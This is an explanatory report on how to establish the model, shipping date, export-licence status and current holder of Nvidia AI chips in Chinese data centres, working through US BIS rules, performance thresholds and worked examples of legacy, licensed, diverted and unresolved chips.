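# Tracing the origin and export-licence status of AI chips held by Chinese cloud providers

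## What has to be established about a chip in a Chinese data centre

Chinese cloud companies run AI on a mixture of foreign and domestic processors, and the United States restricts the export of the most powerful foreign ones. Tracing a chip's provenance means working out where it was made, who sold it, when it crossed the border into China and under what permission. The model name alone settles surprisingly little. Two Nvidia A100s can sit side by side in one hall, one of them a lawful purchase from 2021 and the other smuggled in 2024, and both will run the same software at the same speed. ("Lawful" here means lawful under US rules. Chinese importers answer to a separate set at home.)

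### Chips, servers and the companies that run them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a great many small calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, such as the A100 and its successor, the H100. Manufacturers mount several chips, commonly eight in the H100 generation, in a server, which is a computer with the ordinary processors, memory and network links that the chips need to work. Operators stack servers in racks, the tall cabinets that fill a data centre. Some newer systems are far bigger, and Alibaba's latest joins 128 of its own chips in a single server, according to IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026).

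Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors, system integrators and other partners, and individual accelerators become much harder to trace once they travel inside complete servers, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). An invoice may well describe a server from another company, so the reader has to work out which chips were inside.

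Alibaba is the largest seller of AI cloud services in China. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan gave it 42% of a 58.1 billion yuan market in the first half of 2026, ahead of ByteDance's cloud arm Volcano Engine, Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime, according to *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026) on the finance site 金融界. Huawei is not in that top five, but it had the largest share of the market for hybrid cloud, which joins a customer's own machines to a provider's, in the research firm IDC's count for late 2025, according to 新浪网's *中国混合云市场首破千亿！华为拿下最大份额* (2026). The state telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom also sell cloud services.

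The research firm SemiAnalysis puts ByteDance's data-centre capacity on the mainland at about 5.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, against 3.9 for Alibaba, 2.4 for Tencent, 1.1 for Baidu and 1.0 for Huawei, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. ByteDance rents nearly all of its capacity, Huawei built nearly all of its own, and the other three do some of each. The landlord of a building, the owner of the servers and the firm that uses them can therefore be three different companies, which makes it harder to establish who holds a chip.

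### BIS, the EAR and licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and it specifies the goods, the recipient and the conditions.

The controls on AI chips date from August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its best processors to China. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that the government was worried the chips might go to a "military end use" or a "military end user". General rules followed on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The purpose has since widened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes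 it as limiting the computing power with which Chinese companies can build frontier AI models, whether for military or civilian use. The November 2026 rule it discusses also covers companies that rent a chip's computing power from a data centre in another country.

US export rules can apply to a chip made entirely outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over items that are "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), but such items do not necessarily need a licence. *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, treats jurisdiction and licensing separately. Every US-origin item is subject to the EAR wherever it is, including an American office chair in Shanghai, which ordinarily needs no licence.

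Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A foreign-made product can come under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, the threshold for most destinations, including China. Certain items have no minimum. For advanced chips, the more important route is the foreign-direct-product rule. The chip must belong to one of the controlled classes. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or relies on a major piece of equipment that is. An H100 from Taiwan meets both tests because advanced chip plants rely heavily on US design software and machinery. The rule applies to such chips bound for anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

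Export-control jurisdiction over a chip also continues after delivery. A chip that has been in a Guizhou data centre for three years can still need a licence before its owner sells it to another buyer in Guizhou.

### Four facts, and one H100

*Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to using the regulations, lists five kinds of fact that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (financing a weapons project, for instance). An exporter considers these facts before shipping and can take the date for granted. Someone tracing a chip already in China has to establish the date too, because the rules have changed several times. The four useful facts are therefore the chip's model, the date it was shipped, the permission it was shipped under, and who holds and uses it now.

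Take a single chip in a server near Beijing, which the operator describes as an H100.

**Model.** If the chip is really an H800, the operator may have acquired it legally. Nvidia made that version for China to stay under the 2022 limits, and could sell it there without a licence until the United States tightened the rules in late 2023. Labels can also disguise restricted chips. In late 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had allegedly relabelled H100s and H200s and falsified their papers to get them into China.

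**Shipping date.** If the chip is an H100, an operator's claim to have bought a rackful of them before the US export controls is almost certainly wrong. On 26 August 2022 the US government imposed a licence requirement, with immediate effect, on any future export to China or Hong Kong of the A100 and the "forthcoming" H100, according to an Nvidia filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. Nvidia had not finished developing the H100, and the requirement threatened to delay that work, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The August notice bound only Nvidia, so in theory other sellers could have kept exporting for some weeks, until the general rules arrived in October, but hardly any H100s existed then.

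The same claim about an A100 is plausible. Nvidia needed no licence to ship one to China in July 2022, but it did need one that September. The order date does not show whether a chip needed a licence, because the requirement applied to future exports, including some $400 million of sales that Nvidia had already booked.

An H100 in China needs an export licence, and it is now plausible that a chip there has one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) has since made some licensing information public. But a licence for H200s does not cover an H100, and an approval does not prove that any chips were delivered.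 The operator has to link the specific chip to a delivery under its licence, because a genuine licence for thousands of chips could be used to conceal a few hundred smuggled ones.

Even if the licence and the delivery both check out, it still has to be established who holds the chip now and who uses it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports that licensees under the 2026 policy must identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. If the cloud company sells the server to another firm in China, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS can control much as it controls an export. If the company keeps the server but rents it to a customer it should have screened out, it breaches the licence even though the chip hasn't moved.

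The November 2026 rule applies similar reasoning to data centres worldwide. Suppliers and operators need a licence for chips that will give companies with headquarters in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a change of use can trigger the requirement for chips already in place. Morrison Foerster add that this applies whether or not the present holder took part in the original sale.

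### Four findings

An examination of these facts can end in one of four ways.

| Finding | What the evidence has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | The chip reached China before that model needed a licence | An A100 that arrived in 2021 |
| Licensed | BIS licensed this model for this recipient, the chip came in under that licence, and its holder and use still fit the conditions | An H200 still with the cloud company that BIS approved |
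| Diverted | The chip needed permission and had none, or it went to a place, user or use outside its permission | An H100 that a broker sent on from a third country with false papers |
| Unresolved | The evidence is too thin for any of the other three | An A100 with no purchase record |

An H800 that arrived in mid-2023 counts as legacy because no licence requirement applied to it yet. Chips too weak ever to have needed a licence pose no problem. For Chinese-designed chips, the difficulty is establishing who made their parts.

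"Unresolved" is easy to misuse as a euphemism for "diverted". The status of an A100 without an invoice is unresolved, because Nvidia could sell that model freely in China until August 2022 and companies lose invoices. The lack of a licence for an H100 is much stronger evidence of diversion, because in practice that model could lawfully enter China only with one.

Each finding also applies only to an individual chip, because one company's fleet may contain all four kinds. Findings can become outdated, because a legacy A100 becomes a diverted one if its owner sells it without a licence to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to which exports require a licence.

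### Who needs the answer, and how sure they have to be

US prosecutors have the heaviest burden of proof because they must prove a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt. This requires evidence of what a particular person knew as well as where a chip went. BIS can impose civil penalties on the balance of the evidence and without proving intent, so a case too weak for a criminal court may still end in a fine.

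A supplier has to act on much less evidence. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and under the November rule a data centre's refusal to provide enough information about its customers is a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Some suppliers go further than the law requires. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). A test like that does not establish the status of any chip, but it is easy to apply and spares the supplier from having to do so.

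Lenders need to know a chip's export status because chips serve as collateral. The EAR forbid anyone to finance, service or store a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, and a bank that seized diverted H100s would have trouble selling them lawfully. A careful lender wants serial numbers and warranties before lending, and will probably refuse the loan if the chips' status is unresolved.

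Journalists and analysts can work with less certainty if they say how uncertain they are. A reporter with good documents can write that a company appears to have H100s and leave open how it got them. An analyst usually wants totals and can accept error bars, but has to know what a total includes. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, about a third of the market, but didn't specify whether that included the B200 and B300, which smugglers have brought in despite the bar on exporting them to China (Reuters, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, carried by The Standard). The omission is a minor problem for estimating China's computing power, but it makes the figure almost useless for estimating how much of the stock is lawful.

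The cloud company should find it easiest to establish a chip's origin and licence status, with purchase orders and serial numbers in its own files. But it may not know either if it bought through integrators or rents someone else's machines. It needs to be most certain when it applies for a licence, because making a false statement to BIS is itself an offence.

Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose what they know about their chips. A company that admitted to holding diverted chips would give US investigators evidence and could be put on the Entity List. Chinese firms must also seek Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials tied some approvals to purchases of domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio and cautioned firms against buying foreign ones unless strictly necessary. Publishing a count of its Nvidia processors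 could therefore get a company into trouble with both governments. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, the three companies did not respond when Reuters asked about plans to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers.

Although a supplier has to treat that kind of silence as a red flag, an analyst should give it much less weight, because a company whose chips were all lawful would have most of the same reasons to say nothing.

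## Identifying the model and the rule in force when it was shipped

BIS usually controls chips by setting numerical limits rather than by naming models, and the exporter works out whether a product exceeds them. A model's status on a given day therefore depends on its specifications and on the limits in force that day. The specifications of nearly every Nvidia chip are public, but it is harder to establish when each restriction took effect. Three times since 2022, the US government has imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's sales to China by private notice, and outsiders know about those notices only because Nvidia disclosed them to its shareholders.

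### Measuring a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines total processing performance by this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speeds that manufacturers advertise in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) already include this doubling, so in practice one multiplies the advertised teraflops by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest counts.

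Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the speed doubles.

Performance density relates that speed to the amount of silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon itself. BIS counts only logic dies (not memory) with modern non-planar transistors, which all the chips discussed here have. The A100's die measures 826 mm², so its performance density is about 6.0.

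Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips calculations involving zeros. BIS counts speed without sparsity, which is half as much, and multiplies it by the bit length, giving 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Using the advertised figure gives nearly 32,000, which would wrongly put the H100 over the 21,000 limit for the more lenient licensing policy of January 2026.

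The table gives the results for the versions that Nvidia mounts eight to a server. The plug-in cards sold under some of the same names are slower, though not by enough to change their status.

| Chip | Teraflops at 16 bits, without sparsity | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 |
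| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 1,800 |

### The 2022 limits and the slower links

ITPro reported that the notice of 26 August 2022 covered the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The general rule that BIS released on 7 October, whose chip limits took effect on 21 October, also set two conditions. A chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could move at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out.

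A chip that fell below either threshold could ship freely, so Nvidia left processing performance unchanged and slowed the links between chips. The A800 is an A100 whose links run at 400 GB/s instead of 600, and the H800 is an H100 whose links run at 400 GB/s instead of 900. The H800's total bandwidth, including its 128 GB/s connection to the rest of the server, is 528 GB/s, which is below the limit.

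Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one large model, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results and wait longer for them to arrive. A job that fits on a single chip runs about as fast on an H800 as on an H100.

Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, and Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months before the US government stopped the sales, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. An H800 exported lawfully to China without a licence must therefore have shipped between March and October 2023. A 2022 invoice for an H800 is false or describes something else.

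### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, since both exceed the threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance. BIS also added a performance density test to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by linking a larger number of small chips.

The new rule set four thresholds for data-centre chips, and a chip that met any one of them needed a licence or, in some cases, prior notice to BIS. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet none of them.

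| Limit from October 2023 | The H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Far below |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, with density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density too low |

The H20 narrowly misses the third line, which would have covered it at 150 teraflops instead of 148. It falls outside the fourth line because its die is large. Nvidia used the H100's die with most of its processing power disabled, and BIS counts the whole area when calculating density. A chip with the same TPP on a die of 740 mm² or less would have reached the density limit.

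The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power but the same link speed and faster memory. This makes it poor for training large models but good for running them, because a model generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at such work, which is close to its advantage in memory speed (4,000 GB/s against 3,350).

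An H20 shipment could still be unlawful even though the chip fell outside those limits. The chip belonged to a lower control class, and exporters could not knowingly supply chips of that class for a Chinese "supercomputer". The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 teraflops) of 32-bit performance, or 100 petaflops at 64 bits, in no more than 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated in April 2025 that about 2,700 H20s would reach the threshold, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have to split their reported orders of some 1.3 million H20s into about 500 separate clusters to stay below it. It also thought that Tencent had probably crossed the threshold already.

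The calculation favours the think tank's case because it uses the H20's speed of 74 teraflops in TF32, an Nvidia format that keeps only 19 bits of each number. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 teraflops, a cluster would need about 4,500 H20s. The conclusion still holds because an order of 1.3 million is far larger than that. The US government soon gave the same supercomputer risk as its reason for requiring a licence.

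### Telling the variants apart from outside

Investigators can rarely tell an H800 from an H100 in a photograph, because Nvidia built both on the same die and the same kind of module. Cloud catalogues are a little more useful, since they usually state the memory per chip. The H100 and H800 both have 80 GB, while the H20 normally has 96 GB and the H200 has 141 GB, so a listing can distinguish an H20 or H200 from the older two even without a model name.

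Telling an H800 from an H100 requires access to the machine. A customer who rents a whole server can time data transfers between two of its chips, which run at 400 GB/s on the H800 and 900 GB/s on the H100. The H800 is also far slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific programs use but AI models mostly don't. Benchmarking an AI model on one chip is therefore almost useless for telling the two apart.

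### The dates

A rule could bind Nvidia before its published effective date. BIS announced its revised limits on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November. Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that the limits covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, among others. On 23 October the government told the company that part of the rule applied at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The notice covered products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centres, including the A800 and H800.

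The earlier date matters because Nvidia had reportedly been trying to deliver some orders meant for 2024 before the later one, in mid-November (Fortune, 2023, citing the Wall Street Journal). A large H800 delivery from mid-October is therefore quite believable, but one that Nvidia made in November is a problem.

The H20 requirement also began with a notice, which Nvidia's filing dates to 9 April 2025. According to the filing, the government confirmed on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, which is why press accounts such as The Decoder's speak of mid-April. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in that quarter and had to forgo another $2.5 billion in sales. At the price of roughly $12,000 that the Institute for Progress assumes, that is about 380,000 chips sold in the last weeks before the cut-off and 200,000 never shipped. Reports of H20 orders from that spring are therefore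 weak evidence of deliveries. An H20 that left for China on or after 9 April 2025 is lawful there only if a licence covered it.

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but his announcement did not change the regulations. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

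Chips eligible for case-by-case review still need a licence, and this review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments directly from Taiwan or Singapore, including H200s, which means it refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant one.

The table shows the licence status of shipments to an ordinary commercial buyer in mainland China. "Free" means the chip's performance did not trigger a licence requirement, and a dash means Nvidia was not yet selling the model.

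| Chip | Before 26 Aug 2022 | 26 Aug 2022 to 22 Oct 2023 | 23 Oct 2023 to 8 Apr 2025 | 9 Apr 2025 to 14 Jan 2026 | From 15 Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Free | Licence | Licence | Licence | Case by case, if still on US sale |
| A800 | – | Free | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | – | Licence | Licence | Licence | Case by case |
| H800 | – | Free | Licence | Licence | Licence |
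| H20 | – | – | Free | Licence | Licence |
| H200 | – | – | Licence | Licence | Case by case |
| B200 | – | – | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The last column treats the H800 and H20 differently from the H200, although they are no more powerful, because BIS limited the new policy to products already on the US market and capped shipments to China at half the US volume. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so they have essentially no US sales from which to calculate a cap. An application to export one would probably face the old presumption of denial.

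The table also shows that no H200 or B200 in China could have been exported before restrictions applied to it. Nvidia launched both models after the October 2023 limits were in place, so neither could ever be shipped to China without a licence.

The earliest date an H200 could lawfully be in China is later than the table suggests. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). An H200 running in a Chinese data centre in January 2026 therefore did not come from a licensed Nvidia sale.

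It is less clear when that period ended. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation products to China (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). The Hopper generation includes the H100, H20 and H200. She gave no reason and did not say when the last shipment had left. The decision was Nvidia's, and BIS's rule did not change.

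An H200 that arrives after the halt is not necessarily suspicious. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. One of those could reach a mainland rack in December 2026 under a licence that Nvidia had used months earlier. According to the same article, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October covers all Hopper products, so dividing it by the price of an H200 would not give the number of H200s sold.

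### Two identical H800s

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou has two H800 servers of the same make. One came from abroad in June 2023 and the other in January 2024, and neither has a licence.

The October 2022 limits, which applied in June 2023, covered only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and at least 600 GB/s of input and output. The H800 had a TPP of 15,832 but only 528 GB/s of input and output. The exporter therefore needed no licence, as long as the buyer was not on the Entity List and the exporter did not know that the server was meant for a supercomputer. The chips in that server are legacy stock.

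By January 2024 link speed no longer mattered, and a TPP above 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. BIS would normally have refused a licence application, and no licence exists. These chips were therefore restricted and reached China unlawfully, although they have the same design as the others and would pass the same tests.

Suppose the Hangzhou company bought the second server in January 2024 from a Shanghai distributor that had imported it the previous summer. The import was lawful, but the sale probably was not, because the October 2023 requirement covers transfers within China as well as shipments to it. If the company had instead owned the server since the summer and only moved it out of its own warehouse in January, there was no new transaction and the chips are legacy stock. A delivery note dated January 2024 would not be enough to distinguish these cases.

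A shipping date of 10 November 2023 would be the most difficult to assess, because the rule that applied would depend on who the exporter was. The published rule was still a week from taking effect, but the notice of 23 October had already put the restrictions into effect for Nvidia. A reseller in Singapore that had received no such notice could probably have relied on the published date.

### How identification goes wrong

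Tender documents often state requirements without naming a chip. Chinese computing projects commonly give their size in "P", meaning petaflops, and 1,000P at 16-bit precision could be about 1,010 H100s or H800s, 3,200 A100s or 6,760 H20s. If the buyer took the figure from a brochure that assumes sparsity, 505 H100s would be enough. A specification such as "eight GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory each" fits both lawful and unlawful models. Even a tender that names the H100 may add "or equivalent", and the chips delivered may differ from those requested.

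Labels can make a chip look either less or more capable than it is. A smuggler wants a restricted chip to look harmless, as in the case of the relabelled H100s and H200s. A dealer selling inside China has a motive to pass off an H800 as an H100, because the H100 is worth more and the buyer may not test the links. A sticker or sales listing is therefore weak evidence that a chip is an H100. Relabelling an H100 as an H800 would help a smuggler only if they also falsified the date, since both models have needed a licence since October 2023.

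A missing letter in a model name can change whether a shipment appears to have needed a licence. Nvidia's L40 and L40S data-centre cards were both on the company's list of 17 October 2023, but the notice six days later covered the L40S (TPP above 4,800) and not the L40 (about 2,900). Nvidia therefore needed a licence to ship the L40S on 1 November but not the L40. A carelessly written invoice might list either card as an L40.

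Gaming and workstation cards cause the most confusion, partly because Nvidia uses the same silicon in them as in its data-centre products. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has the same processor design as the L40 and L40S, but BIS applies a different test to it. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is controlled only if its TPP is at least 4,800, whatever its density. The 4090 is controlled because its TPP is about 5,300. The October notice covered only data-centre products, so the card could still be shipped freely until 17 November 2023.

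After that, an exporter needed either a licence for the 4090 or an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which requires telling BIS beforehand. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the exception as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips. So a 4090 that entered China in 2024 without a licence was not necessarily diverted. Nvidia also released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700 and needed neither a licence nor the exception.

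Whether a card counts as a data-centre chip depends on how Nvidia designed and sold it, so 4090 Ds don't become controlled data-centre chips when a cloud company installs them in its racks. Neither the presence of gaming cards in a server hall nor the name "GeForce" (Nvidia's gaming brand) is enough to establish whether the cards were exported legally. Workshops in China have also moved 4090 processors onto new boards with twice the memory and coolers that fit a server. Nvidia never sold such cards, so the board's date of manufacture doesn't show when the processor entered China.

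## Proving that older stock arrived before the cut-off

A Chinese company that bought A100s in 2021 still holds them lawfully under US export rules, despite later restrictions. The licence requirement applies to acts such as shipping or reselling a chip, not to possessing one. According to Nvidia's filing, the August 2022 notice covered "any future export". BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* is the section of the EAR that lists what nobody may do without permission. General Prohibition One forbids exporting or reexporting a controlled item without a licence. General Prohibition Three, which governs chips made abroad with US technology, adds "transfer (in-country)". Neither mentions owning or running a chip.

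Legacy status depends on the date of export. BIS commonly lets goods that are already aboard a carrier finish their journey, so a customs entry a few days after a cut-off does not rule out a legacy claim. If BIS later puts the owner on the Entity List, the chips stay lawful where they are, but the owner's suppliers then need a licence to send it spare parts or non-public software.

### Selling or repurposing an old chip

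BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user of an item" within one foreign country. Since October 2022, the licence requirement for advanced chips has covered transfers within China, so if a Hangzhou company sells its 2021 A100s to a neighbouring company without a US licence, those chips count as diverted.

Two situations are less clear. Between 26 August and 21 October 2022, the US restricted A100s only through a notice to Nvidia about its own exports, so a resale between two ordinary Chinese companies in those weeks probably broke no US rule. The H20 raises the same problem on a larger scale. The US restricted it in April 2025 through another notice to Nvidia without changing the published limits, and under those limits a Chinese owner could arguably resell H20s without a licence.

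A company can also make a transfer without selling anything, because the definition includes a change of end use. Suppose a cloud provider bought 6,000 H20s in 2024 for several small clusters and later joined them into one. The combined machine would exceed the EAR's threshold for a supercomputer, and under the regulation's wording that could be a new and prohibited end use. The regulation outranks BIS guidance, but a defence lawyer would point out that the guidance describes an in-country transfer as passing "from one person to another person".

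The reach of the Entity List is also in dispute. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected might divert chips. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing lacked the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was unlawful, wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the worldwide foreign-direct-product rule already covers advanced chips, which would limit the gap to weaker ones. For old stock, McGuire's argument is weak for an A100 but somewhat stronger for an H20 that someone wants to sell to a listed company.

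### General Prohibition Ten

Possessing a chip becomes a problem when someone broke the rules earlier. Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may "sell, transfer, export, reexport, finance, order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use" or otherwise service an item "with knowledge that a violation" connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. This covers nearly everyone who might deal with the chip, such as the cloud company that runs it, the landlord who houses it, the bank that lends against it and the workshop that repairs it.

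The outcome then depends on what the company knew. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a wrong destination or user. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited the rest of that guidance in a June letter to Nvidia. It warns that a company that proceeds despite a red flag it cannot explain risks a finding that it had knowledge, and that deliberately ignoring red flags can increase the penalty. A dealer in Shenzhen offering H100s without papers is a clear red flag.

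GW Thompson Law, a US practice, calls the prohibition "open-ended and expansive", and lawyers can read its limits differently on at least three points.

- **Foreigners.** Most people who handle chips in China are not Americans. In its provisions on goods illegally sent to Libya, BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* applies the same words to any person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". BIS can rarely collect a fine from a Guizhou landlord, but it can put the landlord on the Entity List.
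- **Buyers in good faith.** A cloud company may discover in 2026 that the servers it innocently bought in 2023 were smuggled. On a literal reading it must stop using them, because the text bars "use" by anyone who knows that a violation "has occurred". The narrower reading relies on the paragraph's title, which speaks of "proceeding with transactions", and would spare an owner who merely leaves the machines running.
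- **Ways out.** The regulation states that no licence exception applies. The statute behind it, U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, ends the same ban with "unless valid authorization is obtained therefor". The two are compatible, since an exception is a standing permission that anyone may use and an authorisation is something BIS grants on request. An owner who finds diverted chips in its racks can therefore ask BIS for permission to keep or move them, at the price of confessing to having them.

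The prohibition has no effect on a chip with a clean history. It mainly affects older stock after an unlicensed resale, because it then applies to every later buyer, lender or repairer who knows of that sale.

### Replacement and repair

Data-centre GPUs fail fairly often, so owners of legacy chips may want replacements from abroad. When the US widened its export controls in October 2023, Nvidia warned investors in its *Form 8-K* (2023) that the licence requirement might affect its ability to "support existing customers of covered products".

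The EAR contain a licence exception, known as RPL, for servicing and one-for-one replacement of parts. It is one of the few that BIS kept available for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. The exception depends on the original export having been lawful, so a company that cannot prove legacy status cannot safely use it. Lawyers could also dispute whether a whole GPU module is a "part" of a server or a product in its own right. If a supplier did meet the conditions, an H800 that entered China in January 2024 without an individual licence could still be lawful. An investigator who finds a server with seven chips that arrived before the cut-off and one that arrived after it should ask for the repair ticket before calling the later chip diverted.

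Sending a chip to a workshop inside China is simpler. The workshop does not become the end user if it returns the same chip to the same owner, so the transfer should need no licence, provided the chip was lawful to begin with.

### The records that support a legacy claim

No single document proves that a chip arrived before the cut-off, because few documents record both the chip's identity and its border crossing.

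| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The model, the quantity and when the buyer committed | Whether anything was shipped |
| Invoice | The seller, the price and usually the model | Which chips are in a server sold under another company's name |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | When the goods left, from where and for whom | What the crates contained |
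| Chinese customs declaration | The date of entry, the importer, the declared value and the tariff code | Whether the description was true, and which model it covered, since one code fits many machines |
| Serial number, checked with the manufacturer | Which physical unit this is, roughly when the factory made it and who first bought it | Any later sale |
| Installation log | When the machine first ran at this site and with which chips | How it got there, and whether someone edited the log |

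Only the serial number ties the paperwork to a particular piece of hardware. It is more useful for refuting a claimed arrival date than for proving one. An A100 made in 2023 cannot have reached China in 2021, but one made in 2021 may have spent two years in Singapore before reaching China.

Suppose a company in Chengdu claims 800 legacy A100s. It produces a 2021 invoice for 100 eight-GPU servers, customs declarations for 100 servers from the same month, and a current inventory listing 800 GPUs. These totals agree, so comparing them would reveal no problem. However, the serial numbers show that Nvidia made 40 of the chips in late 2022, after the shipment. Unless the company can show that those 40 were lawful replacements, the evidence supports legacy status for at most 760.

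The installation log can also wrongly count against the owner, because servers bought before a cut-off may have sat in a warehouse for a year before anyone switched them on.

### Used chips

Resale and repair both separate a chip from these records. The original buyer has the invoice and customs declaration but little reason to share them, since they reveal its suppliers and could expose it to US penalties for the sale. A broker who buys from several such owners may mix their chips in one batch. The final buyer gets only the broker's delivery note, dated after the cut-off, and no record of when the chips were imported.

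For most of these chips, even perfect proof of arrival before the cut-off would not establish compliance with export rules. An A100 sold within China in 2024 needed a licence for that sale, so its owner may be able to prove that it was lawfully imported in 2021 and still hold a diverted chip. The H20 is the most likely exception, for the reasons given above.

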